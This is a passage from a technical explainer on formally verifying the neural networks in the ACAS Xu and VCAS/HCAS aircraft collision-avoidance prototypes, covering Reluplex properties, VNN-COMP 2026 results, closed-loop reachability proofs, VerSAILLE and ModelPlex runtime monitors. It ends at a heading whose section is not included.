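| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 ft away | COC | 1 | Proved |

Reluplex checked 171 combinations of a property and a network. It proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The 166 completed checks took about ten days of computing time. Property 6 alone took 50 hours and more than half a million splits.

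Almost all the counterexamples concern property 2, and Katz and colleagues concluded that the error was in the property rather than the networks. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may continue to advise a turn even if the intruder is far away. The designers considered this acceptable.

The counterexample to property 8 was a real error introduced by compression, because the network's advisory for that input did not match the table's. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the designers planned to correct it by retraining the network. As with the interrupted climb in the airliner table, the formal method confirmed a known problem by producing an exact input that anyone can check.

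Katz and colleagues also asked whether a small error in the inputs could change the advisory. A network is locally robust at an input if the advisory stays the same whenever each input value changes by at most $\delta$. They tested one network at five inputs. It was robust at three of them up to $\delta=0.1$, the largest value they tried, and at the other two for $\delta=0.025$ but not for $\delta=0.05$. A lack of robustness is not necessarily a fault, because any network that gives more than one advisory must have a boundary between them, and near that boundary even a tiny change in the inputs can change the advisory. Robustness matters more for inputs far from any boundary in the table, where the advisory should be stable.

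### The same questions nine years later

These networks became a standard test for verification tools. The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other properties on one network, for a total of 186 instances. In 2017 some of these instances took days or never finished. Each tool now has 116 seconds per instance, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen tools took part in this benchmark in July 2026, and three of them, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 instances, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47.

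Ladner and colleagues number the instances without naming the property. If they follow the order of the ten properties, as the pattern of results suggests, the last six compare as follows:

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Vibecheck, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Proved in 5.4 hours | Proved in 5.9 s |
| 6 | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 8.4 s |
| 7 | Timed out | Violated, found in 1.5 s |
| 8 | Violated, found in 11 hours | Violated, found in 1.3 s |
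| 9 | Proved in 28 hours | Proved in 4.8 s |
| 10 | Proved in 5.5 hours | Proved in 4.6 s |

Faster hardware accounts for part of the difference, since Vibecheck uses a graphics processor. But the leading tools also work differently from Reluplex. They calculate limits for the output directly from the limits of the inputs and split the problem only if the output limits are too loose. In the small network with $x$ between −1 and 1, $a^+$ and $b^+$ both lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2, which does not rule out an output of 1.5. If the tool divides the range of $x$ at zero, one of the two units outputs zero in each half, so $y$ is at most 1. Dividing the inputs works well for ACAS Xu because its networks have only five. A deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and calculates such limits but never splits, solved 92 of the 186 instances.

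If the order is read the same way, 39 of the 47 violations concern property 2. Six more concern properties 3 and 4 on three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those networks cover cases where the previous advisory was COC and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation, so COC is a reasonable advisory even when an intruder is straight ahead.

The counterexample to property 7 means that the network can advise a strong turn even though the aircraft will remain vertically separated for another 100 seconds. Such an advisory would be a nuisance but not dangerous. The counterexample does not show whether the table gives the same advisory, so it is unclear whether the fault lies in the compression or in the property.

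Faster tools let engineers repeat the proofs after retraining a network. Retraining changes the weights, so a proof about the old weights no longer applies. In 2017, checking a retrained set of networks would have taken many more days of computing, but the fastest tools can now do it in minutes.

### How likely is a wrong advisory?

A property fails if it has a single counterexample, however unlikely that input is. Another approach is to consider how likely a violation is when the inputs contain measurement errors. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that these errors are Gaussian and calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output is allowed.

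For example, suppose that the small network's outputs of 0.5 or more are forbidden and that the sensor reports $x=0.3$ with a standard deviation of 0.1. A verification tool has shown that every $x$ between 0 and 0.45 gives an allowed output and every $x$ from 0.55 to 1 a forbidden one. Under the Gaussian distribution, these ranges have probabilities of 93.2% and 0.6%, so the output is allowed with a probability between 93.2% and 99.4%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the range between 0.45 and 0.55. If the tool splits this range at 0.5 and proves whether the outputs in each half are allowed, the limits narrow to 97.6% and 97.7%.

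Li and colleagues repeat such steps automatically. Their algorithm always divides the undecided region with the highest probability and stops when the total probability of the undecided regions falls below a chosen threshold. It chooses where to divide by running the network on sample points, keeping mainly those whose outputs are close to the forbidden ones, and cutting along the boundary these points suggest. It then tries to decide each piece using CROWN, a method for calculating limits on the network's outputs. The samples affect only the speed, because the final limits depend on the pieces that CROWN has decided. Li and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu networks and a rocket-landing controller, and report that it was up to ten times faster than basic subdivision methods.

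These limits are less pessimistic than a plain "violated" verdict, but they depend on the assumed distribution. They also apply only to one advisory at one moment. Measurement errors often persist from one second to the next, so multiplying the probabilities does not give the chance of several wrong advisories in a row.

### An alert that comes too late

None of the ten properties requires the aircraft to avoid an NMAC. Property 3, for example, applies when the intruder is at most 1,800 ft ahead and the aircraft are closing at 1,940 ft/s or more, so the distance falls to 500 ft within 0.67 seconds. Even if the ownship starts a strong turn immediately, its heading changes by only 2° in that time, and it moves about 12 ft to the side. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks advise a turn in this situation, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, the turn cannot prevent an NMAC.

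The proof is still useful, because a network that showed COC so close to an intruder would probably do so in less hopeless situations too. But it covers only one decision. Whether a series of decisions keeps the aircraft apart also depends on how the aircraft move between decisions. To check this, Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with the safe regions proved by Jeannin and colleagues, and other researchers have since verified networks over whole encounters.

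The properties also cover little of a network's input range. The box for property 3 makes up about one forty-millionth of that range by volume. Dangerous encounters are concentrated in a small part of the range, so the volume understates the box's importance, but the proof does not cover an intruder 1,900 ft away. Only property 7 covers the entire range, and the network violates it. People also had to think of each property, and property 2 turned out not to describe what the designers wanted. Checking that the networks agree with the table everywhere would not require such a list, but none of the ten properties is such a check.

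All these results apply to 45 networks from an early prototype. Researchers still use these networks to test verification tools because they are public, small and realistic. Solving all 186 instances is therefore evidence about the tools, but a certification authority cannot use it as direct evidence about the logic in an aircraft that has different networks or none.

### Rounding errors

The mathematics of Reluplex assumes exact real numbers, but computers usually round. A common 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. The order of additions inside a network can therefore affect its scores and, if two advisories have nearly equal scores, which one is chosen.

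Rounding creates two problems for a proof. First, the verification tool may round incorrectly and miss a counterexample. Second, even a flawless proof describes a network that computes with exact numbers, but the aircraft's computer would round, so the proof may not hold for the network as it runs in flight.

Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions usually make such calculations at least ten times slower, and a question about a large network can require millions of steps. Every 5,000 steps, Reluplex measured the accumulated error and, if it exceeded one millionth, rebuilt its equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results but do not guarantee that the results are correct.

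The 2017 and 2026 results differ on one network. For property 2, Reluplex reported 35 violations and one proof on 36 networks. The corresponding instances in the competition contain 34 violations and two proofs, and five tools agree on both proofs. The difference could come from rounding or from a small change in how the organizers wrote the property or stored the networks.

VNN-COMP tightened its rules on rounding in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must lie exactly within the input box, and the organizers run the network with a fixed version of the software. If the output counts as forbidden only when a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ is allowed, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives its points,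 but the result does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that other software might still classify such borderline inputs differently.

Ordinary programming errors appear to be a bigger problem than rounding. On the ACAS Xu instances, the organizers penalized 50 results from three tools, including 46 from Agate, whose developer traced invalid counterexamples to a late bug. Vibecheck, which was written over two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, made no errors on this benchmark. The organizers penalized even the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, for one result on another benchmark, which includes counterexamples designed to be hard to find.

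Running the network on a reported counterexample shows whether it is real, but a false proof is more dangerous because the tool reports only that no counterexample exists. PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for rounding, but only on ordinary processors and not on the graphics processors that give the fastest tools their speed. A more general solution is for the tool to write out its proof so that a small independent program can check each step. Katz and colleagues named this as a future goal in 2017, and the organizers of VNN-COMP hope to require it eventually.

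## Proving that the networks avoid collisions over a whole encounter

An advisory changes where the ownship will be a second later, which changes the next input to the network. In the ACAS Xu prototype, it also affects which of the 45 networks computes the next advisory. A series of advisories can therefore begin sensibly and still end in a collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found such a case. Two aircraft fly at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s (68 knots), and the intruder comes from behind and slightly to the left at 1,100 ft/s (652 knots). If neither aircraft turned, the intruder would cross behind the ownship and overtake it on the right, about 4,260 ft away. With the networks' advisories, the encounter develops as follows:

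| Time | Advisory | Distance | Distance if the ownship flew straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | COC | 61,462 ft | 61,462 ft |
| 7 s | Weak right | 54,540 ft | 54,540 ft |
| 30 s | Weak right | 31,859 ft | 31,852 ft |
| 54 s | Strong right | 7,604 ft | 8,857 ft |
| 61 s | Strong right | 254 ft | 4,336 ft |

The first right turn looks reasonable because the intruder is behind on the left. Ten seconds later, the ownship has turned so far that the intruder is behind on its right, but the networks keep advising right turns until the aircraft meet. By then the ownship has turned almost 90° and moved about 3,700 ft sideways into the intruder's path. Property 6 in the previous section requires COC for an intruder far behind, but only if the aircraft fly in almost exactly opposite directions, so it does not apply here.

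To exclude such encounters, a proof must cover the closed loop, which means the networks together with the motion that their advisories cause.

### Following all encounters forward in time

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved closed-loop safety for two simplified systems. Parts of ACAS X were not public, so they built and published their own versions: VerticalCAS (VCAS), which gives climb and descend advisories, and HorizontalCAS (HCAS), which gives turn advisories. Like ACAS X, both start from an MDP and a score table, which networks are then trained to reproduce.

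VCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, and each network has five layers of 25 units. The networks take up 103 KB, compared with 1.22 GB for the table, and choose the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. The proof assumes that the intruder stays level, so each network needs only three inputs: the intruder's relative altitude $h$, the ownship's vertical rate $v$, and the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

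The method is called forward reachability and has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells. VCAS has 653,600 of them, and they are smallest where the aircraft are close in altitude.
2. For each cell and each network, use a network solver to find every advisory that the network gives anywhere in the cell. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 52.5 million solver queries for this, which took 5.5 hours of processor time.
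3. Start with all cells at $\tau = 40$ seconds. For each cell and each advisory possible there, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later.
4. Mark every cell that this region touches and repeat from there. If a marked cell contains an NMAC, the proof fails.

For example, suppose that in one cell the intruder is 200 to 210 ft above the ownship, which is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. If the network can advise DES1500 there and the pilot accelerates downward at 12.2 ft/s², one second later

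$$h' = h - v + 6.1,\quad\text{so } h' \text{ lies between } 204.1 \text{ and } 216.1 \text{ ft,}$$

and the ownship is descending at 10.2 to 12.2 ft/s. If the network can also advise CL1500 somewhere in the cell, the same calculation with an upward acceleration gives 191.9 to 203.9 ft. The analysis follows both possibilities from every point of the cell, even if the network would give only one of them at any particular point.

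The set of marked cells is therefore larger than the set of situations that can arise. If it contains no NMAC, none can happen in the model. Any NMAC it does contain may be real or may come from treating whole cells as reachable.

The calculation must continue past $\tau = 0$ because the intruder might then fly alongside the ownship at the same speed. Julian and Kochenderfer continued until the set of marked cells stopped changing, 29 seconds after $\tau = 0$. Every further step would give the same set, so the proof covers unlimited time. At each step they also added the cells at the highest and lowest altitudes, in case a new intruder appeared from above or below.

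### How much variation the proofs allow

In a reachability analysis, an NMAC counts as possible however improbable it is, so Julian and Kochenderfer had to restrict the pilot more than the MDP does. They began with a pilot who always responds with the average acceleration from the MDP, for example 12.2 ft/s² after CL1500. The aircraft were then at least 390 ft apart vertically at $\tau=0$. When they allowed the acceleration to vary by up to ±5 ft/s², the separation was still at least 101 ft. At ±6 ft/s² it fell to 12 ft and the proof failed. The proof covers a pilot who responds to CL1500 with only 7.2 ft/s², less than the $g/4$ that Jeannin and colleagues required.

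Pilot delay was a bigger problem. With a three-second delay, the analysis found many reachable NMACs even for average accelerations. If the intruder is just above the ownship, the network advises a descent, but a pilot who is still following an earlier climb advisory climbs past the intruder. The network may then reverse its advice, which the pilot again follows too late. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that keeps the current advisory whenever the network would reverse a second time, and with this rule they proved safety. ACAS X could adopt such a rule as an online cost.

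HCAS required far more computation because turns make the motion nonlinear. Analyzing its 74.1 million cells took 14.8 billion solver queries and 227 hours of processor time, even though Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the speeds at 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. They proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart if the ownship turns exactly as advised and the intruder flies straight. The analysis checks separation only once a second, but at these speeds the aircraft cannot close by more than 385 ft in that time, so the margin also rules out an NMAC between checks.

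The proof failed when turn rates differed even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then reduced the penalty for alerts in the MDP and retrained the networks. The new networks were provably safe when both aircraft's turn rates varied by up to 0.2° per second, but they alerted more often. The method could not prove safety for two aircraft with equal speeds, partly because its enlarged cells allowed the intruder to come closer than it really could.

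They also tried allowing for position errors of up to 5% of the distance. The solver took about 100 times longer, and the proof failed because many cells then allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn. In the analysis, the network could alternate between the two turns until the aircraft met. As with pilot delay, they proposed a rule or a heavier penalty against repeated reversals, but they did not report a successful proof with sensor error.

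### Ten encounters with the original networks

The original ACAS Xu networks are harder to analyze because each has 300 units, compared with 125 in an HCAS network, and takes the speeds of both aircraft as inputs. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023) defined ten encounters in which both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks are needed. Each encounter has fixed initial speeds and headings, and the ownship starts somewhere in a 10,000 by 400 ft rectangle. The networks make a decision every two seconds.

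When different parts of the rectangle lead to different advisories, a tool has to split the set of positions and follow each part separately. If two advisories are possible each time, ten decisions produce 512 sets. If the tool does not record which advisory belongs to which set, it may have to calculate 781,250 sets. Many established tools cannot handle this switching between advisories. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) notes that three of them, CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR, did not support closed-loop reachability analysis of VCAS, and presents a method that does.

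Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used two tools, NNV and nnenum, and both proved all ten encounters safe. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per encounter. NNV took 140,819 seconds (about 39 hours), which is about 800 times as long, although the article's conclusion describes the difference as four orders of magnitude. Part of the difference arises because NNV calculates limits for the curved flight paths, whereas nnenum approximates them using numerical simulations.

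The tools also predicted different advisories in two encounters. In a simulation of one of these, with the intruder approaching from directly behind, the ownship positions calculated by the two tools differed by 243 ft on average and by more than 1,000 ft at the maximum. The aircraft stayed much farther apart than 500 ft in every encounter, so the disagreement probably does not affect the verdicts, but it could in an encounter with a smaller margin.

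These proofs are consistent with the collision that Bak and Tran found, because each covers a single pair of speeds and a small set of starting positions.

### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran wanted to cover the whole range of speeds and directions the networks were designed for. They worked backward from collisions, a method called backward reachability.

The proof starts with the intruder at a fixed point, flying east, and the ownship less than 500 ft away. All such situations are divided into 1,267,200 pieces by position, heading, the two speeds, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft are also converging vertically. For a constant turn rate, one second of motion is a linear operation, so a computer can reverse it exactly to find every situation that could have come one second earlier.

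Only some of these earlier situations are relevant, because the network must have given the advisory that led to the collision. To find out which ones, Bak and Tran change the system slightly. It now rounds positions to the nearest step of 500 ft, speeds to steps of 100 ft/s and headings to steps of 1.5° before passing them to the network. The network then behaves like a table, and the search can simply run it for each rounded input. It discards the situations with a different advisory, goes back another second, and continues until one of two things happens:

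- No earlier situation remains. No encounter can then lead to this piece.
- The aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, which is beyond the range of the networks. An ordinary encounter can then end in a collision.

In the second case, Bak and Tran replay the encounter with the original networks and without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, they make the rounding steps smaller and search again. They proved that this procedure eventually either verifies that the system with rounding is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

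It usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute. Bak and Tran had assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who turns exactly and immediately as advised, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions limit what engineers can conclude from a safety proof, but they make a counterexample more convincing, because neither measurement errors nor a slow pilot can explain the collision.

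In another collision, the intruder flew at only 390 ft/s and the encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, and its bearing, measured from −180° to 180°, jumped from one end of the scale to the other. The network's input therefore changed sharply even though the intruder had hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. HCAS avoids this jump by using the intruder's coordinates instead of its distance and bearing, although Julian and Kochenderfer chose coordinates to get tighter limits on the motion.

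Random simulation can also find collisions, but mostly in extreme cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulations, the number that engineers had used to evaluate the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions, typically between a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. In 150 million such simulations, the fastest ownship in a collision flew at 452 ft/s, while the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s. When altitude changed, simulation found about one collision in every 14 batches.

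Bak and Tran did prove that the rounding system has no collisions in one part of the range, when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It does not apply to the original networks unless engineers add the rounding to the system. It also checks for an NMAC only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 ft/s each close 2,000 ft in that time, so they could pass through each other's NMAC volume between checks. Bak and Tran note that the method could be extended to continuous time.

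### Turning a theorem about advisories into a condition on a network

Forward and backward reachability both have to calculate the aircraft's motion and the network's decisions together. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents VerSAILLE, a method that separates the two. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved in dL that no NMAC occurs if every advisory passes their test, so Teuber and colleagues need only show that the network gives no other advisories.

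Let $L_a(s)$ mean that advisory $a$ passes the test in situation $s$. If $p$ is the previous advisory and $N_p(s)$ the one that the network now chooses, the condition is

$$L_p(s)\ \rightarrow\ L_{N_p(s)}(s)\quad\text{for every situation } s.$$

If the previous advisory is still safe, the new one must be safe too. The dL theorem guarantees that a safe advisory stays safe while the pilot follows it. The previous advisory is therefore still safe when the network makes its next decision, and the argument repeats without any time limit. The solver only has to examine single decisions of the network, because the theorem already accounts for the aircraft's motion.

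For example, suppose both aircraft are flying level, the intruder is 400 ft below the ownship, and they will be 500 ft apart horizontally in 19 seconds. The previous advisory is DND, which passes because the ownship will stay above the intruder. The network is allowed to repeat DND or advise CL1500, but not DES1500, because a pilot who descends exactly as advised would be only 36 ft below the intruder after 19 seconds.

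This condition resembles one of the ten properties that Reluplex checked, but VerSAILLE derives it from the hybrid program, so nobody has to guess it. Teuber and colleagues proved that if a sound solver finds no violation of the condition, the dL safety formula also holds when the network replaces the original controller.

The test is hard to apply to networks because it contains squares such as $v^2$, and network solvers accept only linear conditions. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues replaced the curved boundaries of the safe regions with straight lines and used Reluplex to find thousands of unsafe advisories in VCAS networks. But near a boundary, such an approximation can produce counterexamples that the exact formula would not.

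Teuber and colleagues also approximate the curves at first, then check each counterexample against the exact formula. The exact check is feasible because the solver returns a region of inputs in which every ReLU stays either active or inactive. The network is linear there, so the check involves only the three inputs, not the 270 units. Their algorithm, Mosaic, also divides the condition into manageable queries. For one network, it needed about 19,000 queries, where simple rewriting could have produced 39 trillion.

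### Counterexamples in the VCAS networks

Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to VCAS networks with six layers of 45 units. The intruder flies level, up to 8,000 ft above or below the ownship, and between 6 and 40 seconds remain until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In the table, an initial "S" stands for a strengthened advisory.

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples | Running time |
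|---|---|---|---|
| DNC | Safe | 0 | 0.35 h |
| DND | Safe | 0 | 0.28 h |
| DES1500 | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| CL1500 | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| SDES1500 | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| SCL1500 | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| SDES2500 | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
| SCL2500 | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

In one counterexample, the ownship is following CL1500 and would stay safe if it continued. The network then reverses the advisory to a descent of at least 1,500 ft/min, and an NMAC follows six seconds later. The exact check was also necessary, because the DNC network would have failed with the approximation alone.

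The number of regions does not indicate how likely an NMAC is, because a region can be tiny and the boundaries between regions depend on the network's internal structure. This is also the original test, not the safeable one, so some of these advisories might be harmless if the network corrected them in time.

The two proofs do not show that the whole system is safe for unlimited time. The DNC network gives only advisories that pass the test, but if it advises CL1500, the next advisory comes from the CL1500 network, which failed the test. A guarantee for the whole encounter would require all the networks to pass. Teuber and colleagues also ignored COC, so their results do not rule out a network showing COC when the pilot needs to act. When they let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples even for the DNC and DND networks.

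These results are consistent with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VCAS because the networks had different sizes and the methods make different assumptions. Forward reachability considers only situations that the networks' advisories can lead to, starting from 40 seconds away. VerSAILLE considers every situation in which the previous advisory is still safe, including some that these networks' advisories might never lead to. It also sets no upper limit on how hard pilots can accelerate in the advised direction, while Julian and Kochenderfer set both a lower and an upper limit.

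A complete list of unsafe regions can help engineers repair a network. Teuber and colleagues showed this with a network that controls a car's distance from the car in front. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the practice runs in the unsafe regions, and could then prove it safe except at very small distances. Later work in this line has also been about cars. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies dL and network verification to highway driving.

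### What each method covers

| Method | Motion | Time covered | Sensor error | Pilot delay | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, VCAS (Julian and Kochenderfer) | Level intruder, limited range of ownship accelerations | Unlimited | Not included | 3 s, with a rule against repeated reversals | 5.5 processor hours for the network queries |
| Forward, HCAS (Julian and Kochenderfer) | Fixed speeds, nearly exact turns | Unlimited | Tried at 5%, proof failed | Not included | 227 processor hours for the network queries |
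| Forward, ACAS Xu (Manzanas Lopez and colleagues) | Fixed speeds, exact turns, straight intruder | Limited | Only in the ownship's starting position | Not included | 172 s or 39 h per encounter |
| Backward, ACAS Xu (Bak and Tran) | Full range of speeds, exact turns, straight intruder | From entering range to a collision, however long | Not included | Not included | Usually under 1 min to find a collision |
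| VerSAILLE, VCAS (Teuber and colleagues) | Level intruder, every pilot who complies | Unlimited if all networks pass | Not included | Not included | 0.3 to 5.5 h per network |

Most of the running times are not directly comparable because they come from different problems and computers. Bak and Tran made one closer comparison by fixing the speeds at the HCAS values. Their search then proved the larger ACAS Xu networks safe, with rounding, in 60.6 seconds. On 128 virtual processors, that is at most 2.2 processor hours, about a hundredth of the 227 hours for HCAS, although the HCAS proof applies to the networks without rounding.

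Teuber and colleagues compared VerSAILLE with NNV, a forward reachability tool, on the car-following network. NNV took 711 seconds to prove 0.1 seconds of driving safe for 0.009% of the situations. VerSAILLE took 124 seconds to prove all the situations safe for unlimited time. The comparison excludes the work of first proving the dL theorem that VerSAILLE needs. Jeannin and colleagues' theorems exclude turns, so VerSAILLE could not use them to check the ACAS Xu networks.

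Sensor error is the largest gap in the table. ACAS X averages its scores over many possible intruder positions, whereas the networks in these proofs receive a single position, which is correct in all the successful proofs. The proofs also simplify how aircraft respond. In the turn models, the ownship reaches its new turn rate instantly. In *ACAS Xu Benchmarks*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed more closed-loop test cases and published simulation code with both this simple motion and a model of an F-16 fighter, so others can test whether a result depends on the simplification.

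Recent work has not closed these gaps. The 2026 benchmark of Ladner and colleagues still covers only single decisions. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, still cite Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis as the source of closed-loop guarantees for HCAS and VCAS. They also point out that the full specifications of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu have up to 10,000 times as many states as these systems. The HCAS proof alone required billions of solver queries.

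## Correcting wrong advisories in flight

Researchers have found unsafe advisories both in score tables and in the networks that replace them. Engineers can recompute the table, retrain the network, or have the aircraft's computer check advisories and correct any that are unsafe before the pilot hears them.

### Three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X

In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues were discussing with the ACAS X developers how the system could use the proved safe regions. One proposal was to change the MDP to give a prohibitive penalty to any advisory outside its safe region. The computed table would then avoid such advisories from the start, but someone would have to choose the size of the penalty.

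Another proposal was to add an online cost to advisories that fail the safe-region test. ACAS X already adjusts its scores this way near the ground, so the change would fit easily into the existing software. Here too, the result depends on the size of the cost. Suppose the table scores DNC at −10 and CL1500 at −14, and only CL1500 passes the test. A cost of 3 leaves DNC ahead, while a cost of 5 puts CL1500 ahead. Other online costs could reverse the order again.

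The third proposal was to check the final advisory and replace it if it fails the check. This doesn't depend on tuning a cost, and the safety theorem applies as long as the aircraft behave as modeled, but ACAS X would need an additional component. In the interrupted climb found in run 13, this component would discard DNC and issue CL1500. Because it acts last, it would also catch unsafe advisories that arise from interpolation or online costs, both of which the comparison with the table left out. But it could also bring back an advisory that the online costs had rightly ruled out, such as a descent near the ground, so it would have to check for that too.

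Any of these schemes would intervene less often with the safeable test than with the original one. Neither test helps in an unresolvable state.

### Deriving a monitor from a model

The replacement scheme is based on ModelPlex, a method that turns a verified dL model into a check for use during operation. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, explain it with a water tank. The water level $x$ must stay between 0 and $m$. At least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller chooses a flow $f$, which is negative when the tank drains:

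$$f:=*;\ ?\left(-1\le f\le \tfrac{m-x}{\varepsilon}\right);\ t:=0;\ \{x'=f,\ t'=1\ \&\ x\ge 0\wedge t\le\varepsilon\}$$

The upper limit on $f$ prevents the tank from overflowing before the next decision.

The safety proof concerns all runs of this program. A monitor needs to know whether at least one run could have led from the previous measurements to the new ones. In dL, $\langle\alpha\rangle P$ means that some run of $\alpha$ ends with $P$ true, so the question becomes $\langle\alpha\rangle(x=x^+\wedge f=f^+\wedge t=t^+)$, where the plus signs mark the new values. KeYmaera X simplifies this formula step by step:

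1. It considers one round of the loop at a time, because a run fits the model if every round does.
2. It replaces $f:=*$ with "there is an $f$" and turns the test into an ordinary condition.
3. It replaces the differential equation with its solution, $x+ft$.
4. It inserts the measured values $f^+$ and $t^+$ and eliminates the remaining quantifiers.

The result is plain arithmetic:

$$-1\le f^+\le\tfrac{m-x}{\varepsilon}\ \wedge\ x^+=x+f^+t^+\ \wedge\ x\ge 0\ \wedge\ x^+\ge 0\ \wedge\ 0\le t^+\le\varepsilon.$$

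Suppose the tank holds 97 liters, its limit is 100, and the controller runs every 10 seconds. The largest permitted inflow is then 0.3 liters per second. If the controller commands 0.5, the first condition fails before the valve opens, and a controller monitor substitutes a flow proved safe. If it commands 0.3, the tank should hold 98.2 liters after four seconds. A reading of 98.6 violates the second condition, and a model monitor reports that the tank isn't behaving as the model predicts.

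Mitsch (2018) emphasizes in *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover* that the computationally intensive reasoning happens beforehand, so the running system only has to evaluate a formula. ModelPlex also allows for rounding by representing each number as a small range that is certain to contain it. It accepts $x\le m$ only if the top of the range for $x$ is no higher than the bottom of the range for $m$. Rounding can therefore cause an unnecessary intervention but cannot make ModelPlex miss a violation.

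Mitsch and Platzer tested the method on models of cars, trains and a robot. Applied to the advisory step of Jeannin and colleagues' model, the same steps give

$$(w^+=w\wedge v_{lo}^+=v_{lo})\ \vee\ \big((w^+=-1\vee w^+=1)\wedge L(w^+,v_{lo}^+)\big).$$

The system must either keep its advisory or choose one that passes the test $L$. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* points out that a monitor that checks such a rule compares only the values before and after a decision, so it works even for a controller that nobody can inspect.

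A monitor would help with the VCAS networks. In the counterexample from Teuber and colleagues, it would reject the reversal to a descent and keep CL1500. Keeping the previous advisory would remedy every violation they found, because their condition applies only when that advisory is still safe. A monitor also has to check only the current input, not every possible one.

### When the aircraft leave the model

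The controller monitor accepts an unchanged advisory without testing it again. The proof justifies this only while the intruder keeps its vertical rate constant. If the intruder levels off, the old advisory may become unsafe, and only the model monitor would detect the change.

In the earlier encounter, the ownship receives DES1500 and the intruder, 500 ft below and climbing, levels off immediately. If the pilot responds at once, as before, then after four seconds the intruder is level and 400 ft below the ownship, and 15 seconds remain until the horizontal distance is 500 ft. DES1500 now fails the test, because a pilot who keeps descending as advised will be only 25 ft above the intruder by then. DND passes, because the ownship needs only 39 ft to stop its descent. The theorem applies again from this situation, provided the intruder stays level. Even if the pilot kept descending for three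 more seconds before responding, the ownship would level off about 286 ft above the intruder.

If the intruder maneuvers later, there may be no advisory that passes. The model monitor can then report only that the encounter is outside the model, so the proof no longer applies.

A prediction monitor is designed to intervene earlier. It accepts a decision only if the system would stay safe until the next decision, even if the motion deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. Mitsch and Platzer show that some such bound is necessary. If the motion can deviate without limit between measurements, no monitor that checks only those measurements can guarantee safety, even if it switches to the fallback action.

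For an aircraft, the bound could be an intruder acceleration of a quarter of gravity. In one second, this moves the intruder only 4 ft but changes its vertical rate by about 480 ft/min. If it keeps the new rate for 19 seconds, it will end up another 153 ft from its predicted position. A prediction monitor would have to allow for this deviation, so it would reject more advisories.

Because measurements contain errors, a model monitor that requires exact equality would raise an alarm almost every second, so the model has to include some tolerance. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that cannot measure every quantity exactly. Its monitors check whether the measurements are compatible with some behavior of the model. With a generous tolerance, however, a monitor would take longer to detect that an intruder is gradually leveling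 off.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) goes beyond a fixed fallback by changing the equations of motion, the controller and the safety proof together. If the first model turned out to be wrong, a system could switch to another with its own proof. For ACAS X, each maneuver would first need a suitable model with a safety proof.

### A network with a table of its mistakes

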